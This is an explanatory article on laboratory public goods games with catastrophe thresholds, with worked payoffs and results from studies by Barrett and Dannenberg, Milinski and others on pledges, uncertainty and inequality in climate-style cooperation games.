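# Laboratory experiments on voluntary pledges and catastrophe thresholds in public goods games

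## What is a public goods game with a catastrophe threshold?

In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to give to a common fund that benefits all players, whether or not they gave. Economists run it in laboratories with real money to study when people will pay for something that nobody can be excluded from enjoying, such as a stable climate. Some experimenters add a catastrophe threshold, a total contribution below which every player suffers or risks a large loss. In one such experiment, ten students each had €11 to give or keep, and each stood to lose €15 if the group gave too little.

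Climate negotiations prompted much of this work. In 1992 governments agreed, in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and negotiators then spent years trying to identify the point at which danger begins. In the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* of 2009 they settled on keeping warming "below 2 degrees Celsius". But each country chose its own emission cuts, and the pledged cuts fell far short of the goal. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the national pledges and added a review, in which experts check each country's progress towards its own pledge and all the parties periodically take stock of progress towards the common goal (Barrett and Dannenberg 2016, *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*). It is hard to tell whether this works, because nobody can observe what countries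 would have emitted without the agreement. In a laboratory, researchers can compare groups that play a game with a review to groups that play the same game without one.

### The game without a threshold

The standard version appears in CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a set of instructions for classroom use. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each player privately decides how many tokens to put into a "project" and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing, so that

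income = (20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contribution of all four).

Economists call the game linear because every token adds the same 0.4, whether it is the first or the eightieth. The formula gives these incomes for a player who gives nothing and for one who gives everything:

| Total from the other three players | Income from giving 0 | Income from giving 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
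| 12 | 24.8 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 44 | 32 |

In every row, the player earns 12 tokens less by giving everything than by giving nothing. Each token given returns only 0.4 to the giver, a net loss of 0.6, whatever the other players do. Each player's best choice is therefore to keep all 20 tokens, and the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only his or her own) is for everyone to give nothing. But each token given pays the group 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 tokens in total, so each player earns 32 if everyone gives everything and 20 if everyone gives nothing. A game of this kind is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated.

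Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give the general condition for the dilemma. Suppose there are *n* players and each token contributed returns *a* to every player. Contributing one more token then changes the giver's own income by −1 + *a* and the group's income by −1 + *na*. The dilemma exists whenever *a* is below 1 and *na* is above 1. Here *a* is 0.4 and *na* is 1.6.

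Real players give more than this theory predicts, at least at first. When Fehr and Gächter had groups play the four-player game for ten rounds, contributions fell to very low levels, and between 53 and 75 percent of players gave nothing in the last round. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) offered an explanation for the decline. They asked 44 students in Zurich, playing the game once, to fill in a table showing how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 20 tokens. In each group a die picked one player whose table would count for real money, so careless answers could lose them money. Half the students were conditional cooperators, players who contribute if they expect others to. Thirteen students, about 30 percent, wrote zero in every row. Six more matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less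 as the others gave more.

Most conditional cooperators also chose to give slightly less than the others' average, and only 11.9 percent of their entries exceeded it. If they play repeatedly with people who give nothing, the average falls, and they lower their own contributions in response. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, later attributed the decline in contributions to this imperfect matching. The original experiment had only 44 students. FORRT's replication record, *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, lists one repeat, in which Herrmann and Thöni found a comparable share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix among the remaining players.

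### Adding the threshold

Suppose each of the same four players now loses 15 tokens if the group gives less than a catastrophe threshold of 40 tokens.

If each player gives 10, the group just reaches the threshold and each player earns 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26. A player who gives nothing instead keeps 20 tokens and collects 12 from the project, but the total drops to 30 and the loss of 15 leaves that player with 17. Holding back one token is worse, at 11.6, because the player gives almost as much and still suffers the loss. Giving one token too many yields 25.4. No player gains by changing only their own contribution, so "everyone gives 10" is a Nash equilibrium, which it was not before.

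Everyone giving nothing also remains an equilibrium. Each player then ends up with 5 tokens, but no player can rescue the group alone, because one player's 20 tokens fall short of the required 40. A player who gave all 20 would finish with −7.

The threshold turns the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, a game with several equilibria, in which cooperating is profitable for each player if enough others cooperate. A player's best choice depends on how much they expect the others to give. Adding 10 is profitable if the others seem likely to give 30 between them, but a waste if they seem likely to give 6. Many later experimenters call games of this kind collective-risk social dilemmas, after *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008).

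The loss must be big enough to outweigh the gain from giving nothing. With a loss of 5 tokens instead of 15, a player who gives nothing while the others give 10 each earns 27, more than the 26 from also giving 10, so the dilemma returns.

In the example, tokens beyond the fortieth still return 1.6 to the group, so the players would do better still by giving all 80, and a prisoners' dilemma remains alongside the coordination game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, removed the group's gain from exceeding the threshold by selling contributions at two prices. Each of their ten players could buy 10 poker chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1.00. Every chip given to the common fund returned €0.05 to each player, or €0.50 to the group. The group therefore gained from every cheap chip, but expensive chips were worth buying only to reach a threshold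 of 150 chips and avoid a loss of €15 per player. There were only 100 cheap chips, so the group needed 50 expensive ones.

When every player gives 15 chips in this design, each finishes with €12.50, not counting a separate reserve. When every player gives all 20, each finishes with €10, so giving more than 15 leaves the whole group worse off. A player who gives nothing while the others give 15 finishes with €2.75. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formulas, if the loss from the catastrophe is below €2.50 at these prices, the group does better to buy only the cheap chips and accept the catastrophe. Between €2.50 and €5.25, averting it is best for the group, but each player would still rather let the others contribute, which makes the game a prisoners' dilemma. From €5.25 up, it is a coordination game. The actual loss was €15, well inside that last range. All of this assumes that the players know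 where the threshold is; when they know only a range of possible values, the game can become a prisoners' dilemma again.

### Settling on an equilibrium

A group may not reach the second equilibrium even when one exists. In the four-player example, everyone giving 10 is only one way to reach 40. Two players could instead give 20 each while the other two give nothing. The givers would earn 16 and the others 36, but a giver who gave nothing instead would earn only 13. That split is therefore also an equilibrium, as is every other division of the 40 tokens. The players all want to reach the threshold but disagree about how much each should give.

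Equal shares are a useful focal point, meaning a choice that players expect one another to make because it stands out from the alternatives. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the focal point is 15 chips each, which was the most common contribution when players knew the threshold.

Players can also communicate before contributing. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, each player first made a nonbinding proposal for the group's total contribution and a nonbinding pledge of how much he or she would contribute. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. They can still matter by changing what players expect.

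Cheap talk is credible when it is both self-committing and self-signaling. A pledge is self-committing if the player who made it gains by keeping it when the others believe it. It is self-signaling if players make it only when they want to keep it. In the four-player game with a threshold, a pledge of 10 tokens is self-committing. If the others believe it and give 10 each, keeping the pledge yields 26 and breaking it yields 17. Without a threshold, the same pledge is not self-committing, because breaking it always leaves the player 6 tokens better off. Self-signaling is harder to achieve even with a threshold, because a player who secretly meant to give nothing would still benefit from the others' contributions, which pay out to everyone, and so has a reason to make the same pledge as an honest player.

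Barrett and Dannenberg think earlier experiments fit this reasoning fairly well. Communication often helps in coordination games. In games where cooperating runs against a player's own interest, it helps only sometimes, and it works best when a small group meets face to face and people can extract promises from one another.

### How experimenters run these games

The players are nearly always university students, which is one reason to be careful about applying the results to governments. They sit at linked computers and do not learn who else in the room is in their group. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, a letter identifies each player on screen.

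Experimenters pay players in cash, based on what each player and their group did. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2016 experiment, a player could take home between €0 and €38.50. The payment gives players a reason to think about their choices and makes being generous cost them money. Experimenters usually also give each player a reserve that they can lose but cannot contribute, so that a catastrophe doesn't leave them owing money. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player €20 in 2012 and, in most groups, €19 in 2016.

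Experimenters look for causes by comparing treatments, which are versions of an experiment that differ in a controlled way. They assign players to treatments at random, so generous or cautious people should turn up about equally often in each, and a large difference in contributions probably comes from the rules. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg put 100 students into each of four treatments, which differed only in what the players knew about the threshold and the loss.

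The instructions use neutral language. Fehr and Gächter's players gave to a "project", and those who could punish one another did so by assigning "points". The instructions in the 2016 experiment did not mention climate change, cooperation or catastrophe, because students might otherwise act on their opinions about the climate instead of responding to the payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg also see the neutral wording as a reason to apply their 2012 results to other problems with a dangerous threshold, such as fish stocks that collapse below a minimum population, or antibiotic use that breeds resistance.

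Players who misunderstand the rules can appear selfish or generous, so experimenters ask them test questions about the payoffs before play begins. Barrett and Dannenberg added practice rounds, five in 2012 and three in 2016, and reshuffled the groups after each round so that players had no history with their group when the real game began. They used a computerized spinning wheel to decide chance events, and in 2012 a volunteer started it while everyone watched.

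Members of a group see one another's pledges and share one outcome, so their choices are not independent. One player's low pledge may discourage four others. Researchers therefore usually treat the group as the unit of analysis. The 100 students in each of the 2012 treatments count as ten observations, and the 195 students in the 2016 experiment count as 39. When Barrett and Dannenberg analysed individual choices in the later experiment, they adjusted their margins of error for similarities between members of the same group. Fischbacher and colleagues could count all 44 of their students separately because each played once and decided without seeing what anyone else had done.

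With so few groups, experiments can reliably detect only large effects. If seven of ten groups avert the catastrophe in one treatment and four of ten do in another, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

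## Do groups avert a catastrophe when they know where the threshold is?

Groups that know the threshold often reach it if missing it would probably cost them more than reaching it, but a sizable share still fail. The best-known evidence comes from the first collective-risk game, which Milinski and colleagues published in 2008.

### The founding experiment

Six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds they chose, without talking, whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and after each round they saw what every member had given. The target was €120, half of the group's combined money, or an average of €2 per player per round. If the group reached it, each player kept whatever they had not given. If the group fell short, all six lost everything they had left with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the treatment.

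Players earned no return on their contributions. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that the money went towards a newspaper advertisement on climate change. The players therefore knew what the game was meant to represent.

When the risk of catastrophe was 90 percent, five of ten groups reached the target, and the other five fell only slightly short. One of ten groups succeeded at 50 percent risk, and none did at 10 percent.

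Part of this pattern follows from the payoffs. A player who pays a fair share of €20 is certain to keep the other €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps the full €40 only if the catastrophe does not occur.

| Risk of losing everything | Everyone pays €20, target reached | Nobody pays (expected) | Player pays €20, target missed (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €2 |
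| 50% | €20 | €20 | €10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €18 |

At a 10 percent risk, the group does better on average to keep its money and take the chance, so the ten failures in that treatment do not reflect a breakdown in cooperation. At 90 percent, reaching the threshold has five times the expected payoff of contributing nothing. At 50 percent, the two expected payoffs are equal, but a cautious player should still prefer a certain €20 to a coin toss for €40.

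The same arithmetic gives the most a player would pay to save the group. With a probability *p* of losing everything, paying *c* is worthwhile as long as 40 − *c* is at least 40 × (1 − *p*), so *c* can be at most 40*p*. That is €36 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €4 when it is 10 percent. Six players would therefore pay up to €216 in total at 90 percent, far more than the €120 required, but no more than exactly €120 at 50 percent. At 50 percent, if one player gives less than €20, the group can reach €120 only if another gives more than the rescue is worth to him or her.

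This calculation applies at the start of the game, and the comparison changes in later rounds because players can't recover money they have already contributed. If everyone has given €2 in the first round of the 50 percent treatment, continuing to the target still leaves each player with €20, while stopping leaves an expected €19. Nine of the ten groups still missed the target, so the players either did not reason this way or did not trust the others to keep contributing.

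### Why groups fail when success would pay

A narrow miss is the worst outcome, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. A group that stops at €118 has contributed almost all the money needed, and at a 90 percent risk of catastrophe its members keep about €2 each on average. If none of them had contributed, they would have kept €4 each on average.

The 2008 experiment had too few groups to show in detail how this happens, but a recent replication had three times as many. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) had 30 groups of students in Nottingham play the 90 percent game in early 2023, using pounds instead of euros and putting the contributions toward planting trees. Most groups reached the target.

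The groups started late, and their average contributions stayed below the required average of £12 per round until round 8. Each player has a reason to wait to see whether the others will pay before risking much money. But a group that gives £10 a round for seven rounds has £70 and needs nearly £17 in each of the last three. The players also had to keep the running total with pen and paper because the screen did not display it.

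Players also paid very unequal shares. Of the 180 players, 65 gave less than the fair share of £20, and a player's first choice predicted his or her total fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.61). The others often made up the difference, which could still leave them better off. If two players give nothing, the remaining four can each pay £30 and keep £10, which is better than the £4 they could expect if the group missed the target. If three give nothing, the other three would have to pay their full £40, and reaching the target is no longer worth it. Real groups roughly fit this pattern. Those with four or five low contributors could hardly ever close the gap, though in one such group two players managed it by giving £28 and £40, which left the second player with nothing.

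Milinski and Innocenti call players who contributed less than £20 in total "extortioners", because their refusal to pay forces the others to choose between covering for them and losing everything. The label is stronger than the data support, because it applies even to a player who stopped at £18, and totals alone don't show whether a player meant to exploit the group or had lost faith in it.

Finally, the players could not talk, so they could not agree on equal shares, make promises or ask who would cover the last few pounds. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that players did better when they could signal their mood and expectations. The signals did not sway committed free riders, but they helped more cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind. When Barrett and Dannenberg let players exchange proposals and pledges,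 18 of 20 groups that knew the threshold reached it. Their players also practised first, which may have helped. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the 2008 experiment, told the news agency IPS that failed groups might learn to reach the target if they played again. Communication may therefore explain only part of the difference between 18 of 20 and five of ten.

### Earlier targets

If groups fail because they start late, an earlier deadline might help. Milinski and co-workers tested this in 2011 with 57 groups. They gave "rich" players €40 to spend and a reserve of €60, and "poor" players €20 to spend and a reserve of €30. The target was again €120, but a group that missed it risked only its reserves, which it had a 90 percent chance of losing. In half of the treatments, the group also had to collect €60 by the end of round 5. If it did not, there was a 20 percent chance in each later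 round that everyone would lose a tenth of their money.

The early target brought contributions forward, with both kinds of group giving heavily up to round 5 and less after that. In mixed groups of three rich and three poor players, the rich made up for what the poor did not give, which they had not done without the early target. But final success barely changed. About 60 percent of the mixed groups reached €120 without the early target, and two-thirds did with it. The mixed groups that failed came closer with the early target, averaging €113 instead of €97.

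All the rich groups succeeded, with or without the early target. Success was worth more to them than to the players in the 2008 experiment, because a rich player who paid €20 finished with €80, against an expected €46 if nobody paid. The poor groups had a far harder task because their spending money added up to exactly €120, so every player had to give all of it. None of the eight poor groups without the early target succeeded, compared with three of the nine that had it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five, by Fisher's exact test.

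In the 2026 experiment, Milinski and Innocenti had 30 groups replay the original game and put 60 others under more pressure by adding checkpoints. These 60 groups had to collect 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the target by rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. In half of them, each missed checkpoint cost every player £1. In the other half, the cost rose from £1 to £4, £8 and then £16. Groups could avoid these losses at no extra cost, because contributions made to meet a checkpoint also counted towards the final target.

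Even so, 21 of the 30 groups that faced a constant loss for missing a checkpoint missed at least one, as did 18 of the 30 that faced a rising loss. Contributions rose as a checkpoint approached and fell after it. The share of groups that reached the final target was almost the same in all three treatments. Four groups with the rising loss paid so much for missed checkpoints that they could no longer reach the final target. Successful groups with checkpoints overshot the target by more than those without, so some of the extra money was wasted. Both experiments suggest that an earlier deadline has more effect on when people contribute than on whether they contribute enough.

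### Delayed benefits

Players in these games learn within the hour whether they have saved their money, but Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) varied when the benefit arrived and who received it in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Each player had €40 to spend and could earn another €45. If the group collected less than €120, it had a 90 percent chance of losing the €45 payments. Some groups would receive the payments the next day and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the experimenters would spend the money on planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit later generations.

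The Max Planck Society gives the results in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013):

| When the benefit arrives | Groups that reached €120 | Average collected |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| As oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The first two rows test the effect of delay more cleanly because they differ only in the date of payment. Their success rates differ in the expected direction, but with only ten groups in each treatment, the difference could easily be due to chance.

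The effect of the oak tree treatment is unlikely to be due to chance, but the treatment did more than delay the benefit. It also gave the benefit to other people. A player in the next-day treatment who paid €20 in a successful group finished with €65, against an expected €44.50 if nobody paid. In the tree treatment, the same player finished with €20, against €40 if nobody paid. Players in the tree treatment still gave €9.50 each on average, although success could not earn them any money. Many of them therefore put some value on the trees or on the climate advertisement that their contributions paid for. The result is evidence of how much people will give up for strangers in the future, and only indirect evidence of patience.

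### Unequal players

In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, a 2019 working paper published in a journal in 2021, Waichman, Requate and colleagues found that groups with unequal wealth did not fail more often than equal groups, although they had expected them to. Inequality might seem likely to cause more failures because players who differ in wealth have no obvious way to split the cost. Equal payments take a bigger share from the poor, and payments in proportion to wealth require more from the rich.

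They ran the ten-round game with 510 students in Kiel and Rostock. A group that missed €120 faced a two-thirds chance of a catastrophe, which took 75 percent of what each player had left. The expected loss was therefore half, as in the 50 percent treatment of 2008. They then varied the players' wealth, the size of their losses, or both:

| Treatment | Difference between players | Groups that succeeded |
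|---|---|---|
| Equal | None: all have €40 and would lose 75% | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Unequal wealth | Three have €48, three have €32 | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Unequal loss | Three would lose 90%, three 60% | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Both | The poor would lose 90%, the rich 60% | 13 of 22 (59%) |

Most surprisingly, more than half of the groups with both inequalities reached the target. A rich player in these groups expects to lose 40 percent of €48 if the group fails, and a poor player 60 percent of €32. Both come to €19.20, so six players who cared only about their expected earnings would be willing to pay at most €115.20 in total. That is not enough to reach the target, so they would have given nothing.

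Waichman and colleagues conclude that inequality may even help, but the evidence for this is thin. Only the difference between the treatments with unequal losses and no inequality came close to statistical significance, with a *p*-value of 0.06 on a chi-square test. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is about one in eight. The figures better support the more cautious reading that inequality did no visible harm, although with 21 groups per treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

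Their explanation for why equal groups failed is still plausible. When everyone has the same money and the same risk, €2 per round is clearly the fair payment, so anyone who gives less is clearly cheating. Half of the players in equal groups gave exactly €2 in the first round. Players may refuse to make up for a cheat's shortfall even if they lose money as a result, but they may be more forgiving in unequal groups, where fairness is harder to define. The last round fits this explanation. Of the groups that could still reach the target at that point, five of 13 equal groups failed, compared with only four of 43 unequal groups.

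Other experiments disagree on whether groups with unequal wealth are less likely to succeed. Waichman and colleagues cite two in which unequal groups succeeded less often than equal ones. The rates were 62 and 87 percent in an experiment by Burton-Chellew and co-authors, and 20 and 50 percent in one by Tavoni and co-authors. Brown and Kroll found the opposite, with 70 percent of unequal groups succeeding and 60 percent of equal ones. The stakes may explain some of this disagreement. When Waichman and colleagues ran a pilot in which reaching the target paid clearly better than giving nothing, nearly all groups succeeded, equal or not.

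The results are more consistent about who decides the outcome. In the groups with unequal wealth, poor players gave about the same in the first round whether or not their group later succeeded, while rich players gave more in the groups that succeeded. With unequal losses, the outcome depended on the players who stood to lose less. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) reports a similar pattern in a different game, where two rich and four poor players bargained over how much each could keep. Groups that agreed early had an average of 1.7 rich players who made a modest demand at the outset, compared with 0.9 in the others. The number of poor players who did so did not differ significantly.

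## What happens when the threshold's location is uncertain?

Groups contribute less when they know only the range in which the threshold lies. In the experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012, 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold averted the catastrophe, and none of the 20 groups that knew only a range did. Later experiments found a smaller drop in contributions.

### How uncertainty changes the incentives

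In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each player. When the threshold was known to be 150 and the others contributed 15 chips each, a player who contributed nothing gained €5.25 but triggered the €15 loss. Holding back even one chip saved €1 and also triggered the loss.

If the players know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, the average is still 150, but no single chip decides the outcome anymore. Each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player (1 percent of €15). With the usual return of €0.05, the chip is worth €0.20 to the player who gives it and €2 to the group. An expensive chip costs €1, so the group gains from it while the giver loses €0.80.

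The formulas give these expected earnings, leaving out the €20 reserve:

| Chips from each player | Chance of catastrophe | Expected earnings per player | Expected earnings of one player who switches to his or her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | €10 | €18, by giving 10 |
| 15 | 50% | €5 | €9, by giving 10 |
| 10 | 100% | €0 | €0.50, by giving 0 |
| 0 | 100% | −€4 | −€4, by staying at 0 |

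The group does best if everyone gives all 20 chips, which removes the risk of catastrophe. But each player can then earn €8 more by keeping the ten expensive chips. If they all do that, the total falls to 100 chips and catastrophe is certain. A cheap chip then costs €0.10 to give and returns only €0.05 to the giver, so players do better to keep those as well. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

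Barrett and Dannenberg therefore call the game a prisoners' dilemma. The label fits the expensive chips, which a player does best to keep whatever the others do, but it fits the cheap chips less well. If the other nine players give 180 chips in total, even a selfish player gains by giving ten cheap ones.

### The theory behind the game

The game tested a theory about countries cutting their emissions. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) sets out the theory in general form. When countries know the threshold, a country that cuts slightly too little brings the whole loss on itself, because the damage jumps at a single point. When they are unsure where the threshold is, each extra unit of cuts only makes the loss slightly less likely.

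Let *X* be each country's loss from the catastrophe and *f*(*Q*) the probability density of the threshold at a total cut of *Q*. Cutting one more unit saves each country *X* × *f*(*Q*) on average and brings it a benefit *b* from slower warming. A country acting alone compares the cost of that unit with *b* + *X* × *f*(*Q*), which is €0.05 + €15 × 0.01 = €0.20 in the chip game. A group of *N* countries acting together would compare the cost with *N* times that amount, which is €2 in the game.

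Barrett finds that it makes little difference whether extreme values of the threshold are very unlikely ("thin tails") or somewhat more likely ("fat tails"). He finds an exception when the distribution has a sharp upper end, such as the 200 chips in the experiment. Countries can then sometimes coordinate on reaching that upper end if the range is narrow enough.

He also explains why a known threshold should make a treaty easy to sustain, using the 2008 game by Milinski and colleagues in which the risk of loss was 90 percent. Suppose all six players sign a treaty to pay €20 each, and one then leaves. The other five can cut their joint payment to €84, or €16.80 each. The player who left can pay the missing €36 or accept a 90 percent chance of losing €40, and expects to finish with €4 either way. The five remaining members finish with €23.20 each. Staying would have left the sixth player with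 €20, so nobody wants to leave.

This argument depends on the members keeping their commitments and on the sixth player choosing to pay despite having nothing to gain. But it shows how a known threshold can make leaving a treaty a mistake. When the threshold is uncertain, a member loses less by leaving, because the missing contribution raises the risk only a little. The problem then resembles gradual climate change, for which a treaty in Barrett's model can hold only three members, however many countries there are.

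### What the players did

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four treatments with ten groups each. The threshold was either fixed at 150 chips or equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, and the loss was either fixed at €15 or equally likely to lie anywhere from €10 to €20.

| | Both known | Only the loss uncertain | Only the threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that averted the catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
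| Average proposal for the group total | 151.9 | 149.1 | 166.3 | 167.0 |
| Average pledge per player | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Average group contribution | 150.9 | 155.5 | 77.2 | 79.9 |
| Lowest and highest group contribution | 136–159 | 152–161 | 55–107 | 44–120 |
| Players who gave at least what they pledged | 98% | 98% | 18% | 25% |

Even the most generous group with an uncertain threshold gave less than the least generous group that knew the threshold, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. Bad luck with the spinning wheel does not explain the failures either. Only four of the 20 groups gave more than 100 chips, the minimum for any chance of averting the catastrophe. Their chances were 7, 9, 14 and 20 percent, so the expected number of successes among all 20 groups was 0.5.

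Groups that knew the threshold had little room for error. The two that failed each missed the threshold because one player gave much less than he or she had pledged.

When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged slightly more than when it was known but gave about half as much. Their pledges averaged 15.8 chips each, or 158 for the group, which would have given it a 58 percent chance of averting the catastrophe. The totals they proposed at the start were also too low. Only 29 percent proposed the group's best total of 200 when the threshold alone was uncertain, whereas 83 percent of the players who knew both the threshold and the loss proposed exactly 150. In a questionnaire, many players with an uncertain threshold said they had wanted to propose a realistic target or get others to contribute.

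Players' reasons for pledging also differed with what they knew. When they knew the threshold and the loss, 71 percent said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would really give or to build trust. When the threshold was uncertain, 66 percent said their main aim was to get the others to give more. This fits the theory of cheap talk, because a pledge of 15 chips is no longer self-committing when the threshold is uncertain. Even if everyone else keeps their pledges, a player who keeps this one is €4 worse off than if they had given ten chips.

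Trust differed just as much. Ninety percent of players who knew the threshold and the loss said they had trusted the others at least somewhat to keep their pledges, compared with 33 percent when the threshold was uncertain. But players answered after seeing what everyone had contributed, so some may have been describing their disappointment rather than their earlier expectations.

Barrett and Dannenberg also checked whether players had misjudged the risk. In earlier experiments, people who were unsure of a shared resource's size tended to overestimate it and take too much. Here, players guessed on average that the wheel would stop at 151 when only the threshold was uncertain and at 153 when both were, close to the true average of 150. Between 58 and 65 percent of players in each treatment were cautious, preferring a certain €20 to an even chance of €40, but they did not contribute significantly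 more or less than the others.

### Uncertainty about the size of the loss

All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss averted the catastrophe, so uncertainty about the loss did no visible harm. A player could gain €5.25 by giving nothing, but even the smallest possible loss was €10. Giving 15 chips each was therefore an equilibrium whatever the size of the loss, and the players still had a known threshold to aim for.

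In Barrett's theory, only the average loss matters to risk-neutral countries, which care about average outcomes and not how widely they vary. The experiment was a weak test of this, because even the smallest possible loss was too large to make giving nothing worthwhile. A range from €0 to €30 would have had the same average, but some players might have given nothing and gambled on a small loss.

The 2008 experiment, in which groups failed more often at lower risks, is consistent with this result because lowering the risk also lowered the average loss. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at €15 and changed only how predictable it was.

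### Why contributions did not fall to zero

Groups facing an uncertain threshold gave 77 chips on average, although selfish players should have given nothing. Thirty percent of the players gave nothing, and 36 percent gave exactly ten, the number of cheap chips they had. Giving ten cheap chips cost a player €0.50 after returns and earned the other nine players €4.50 in total. A third of the players said they had chosen their contribution because the chips were cheap or as a compromise between their own interest and the group's.

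Even if all ten players gave all their cheap chips, the total would be 100 and catastrophe would still be certain.

It is also possible that players would have given those chips without any threat of catastrophe. To find out, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, had 100 students play the same game without a threshold. They compared the results with the data they had already published:

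| | No threshold | Uncertain threshold | Known threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total for the group | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Average proposal | 116 | 166 | 152 |
| Average group contribution | 49 | 77 | 151 |
| Lowest and highest group contribution | 22–75 | 55–107 | 136–159 |
| Players who gave nothing | 42% | 30% | Not reported |
| Players who gave at least what they pledged | 33% | 18% | 98% |

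The threat of an uncertain catastrophe raised contributions by 28 chips, a statistically significant increase. Thirty-six percent of players gave exactly ten chips both with no threshold and with an uncertain one. Contributions rose because fewer players gave nothing and 25 percent gave some of their expensive chips when the threshold was uncertain. Only two of the 100 players facing an uncertain threshold gave all their expensive chips.

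Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the increase to the higher stakes. Full cooperation leaves each player €4 better off than no cooperation when there is no threshold, and €14 better off when the threshold is uncertain. People also give more in ordinary public goods games when the fund pays a higher return, although the selfish choice is still to give nothing.

The comparison partly relies on older data, but differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the extra contributions, because the players in all three treatments came from the same university and gave similar answers about their attitudes to risk and their trust in other people. The extra contributions were still of little use. Twenty-eight more chips return €1.40 to each player, while nine of the ten groups were certain to lose €15 per player and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of losing that amount.

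### When players do not know the odds

With the spinning wheel, players knew that every value was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested ambiguity, where players know neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values.

In an experiment in Magdeburg, 180 students in groups of six played the ten-round game from 2008, in which each player starts with €40. A group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money. Before rounds 1 and 6, players could make nonbinding proposals for the group's total contribution.

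Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. For another ten, the threshold could be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, and a volunteer drew it at the end from a bag with four balls for each value. The last ten groups had the same 13 possible values, but a student in another room had decided how many of the 52 balls would carry each value, without knowing what the balls were for. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds during the game.

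| | Known threshold | Uncertain, known odds | Uncertain, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average group contribution | €121.2 | €101.4 | €83.0 |
| Lowest and highest | €120–126 | €58–122 | €26–118 |
| Groups that gave at least €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The best total for groups that knew the odds was €100, so the drop from €121 to €101 does not show a failure to cooperate. Giving €100 gave a group a 46 percent chance of averting the loss and left each player with €12 on average. Beyond that point, each extra euro protected less money, because the players had less left to lose. A group that gave all €240 would have been certain to avert the catastrophe, but its players would have kept nothing.

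These players were also much more cooperative than selfish players would have been. If the other five give €84 in total, the sixth can expect €12.37 by adding €16 and €17.85 by giving nothing. Dannenberg and colleagues calculate that a group of selfish, risk-neutral players would give no more than €40 in total. On average, the real groups came close to the best total, but individual groups did not. A group that gave only €58 had a 23 percent chance of averting the loss.

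Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is especially harmful, but the evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. Each treatment had ten groups, and the groups differed so much that a gap of €18 or more would arise by chance about one time in eight, according to a t-test on the published figures. The gap was also not statistically significant in their regressions, which controlled for the groups' first proposals and first-round contributions. It is also impossible to say whether €83 was too little, because the best total depends on odds that the players did not know.

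A group's first-round contributions predicted its later contributions better than its proposals did. In the two treatments with an uncertain threshold, the correlation between first-round and later contributions was 0.72 with known odds and 0.78 with unknown odds. The corresponding correlations for proposals were 0.58 and 0.24, and neither was significant at the 5 percent level. Among the groups facing unknown odds, the one that gave the least, €26 in total, started with €6, and the one that gave the most, €118, started with €14.

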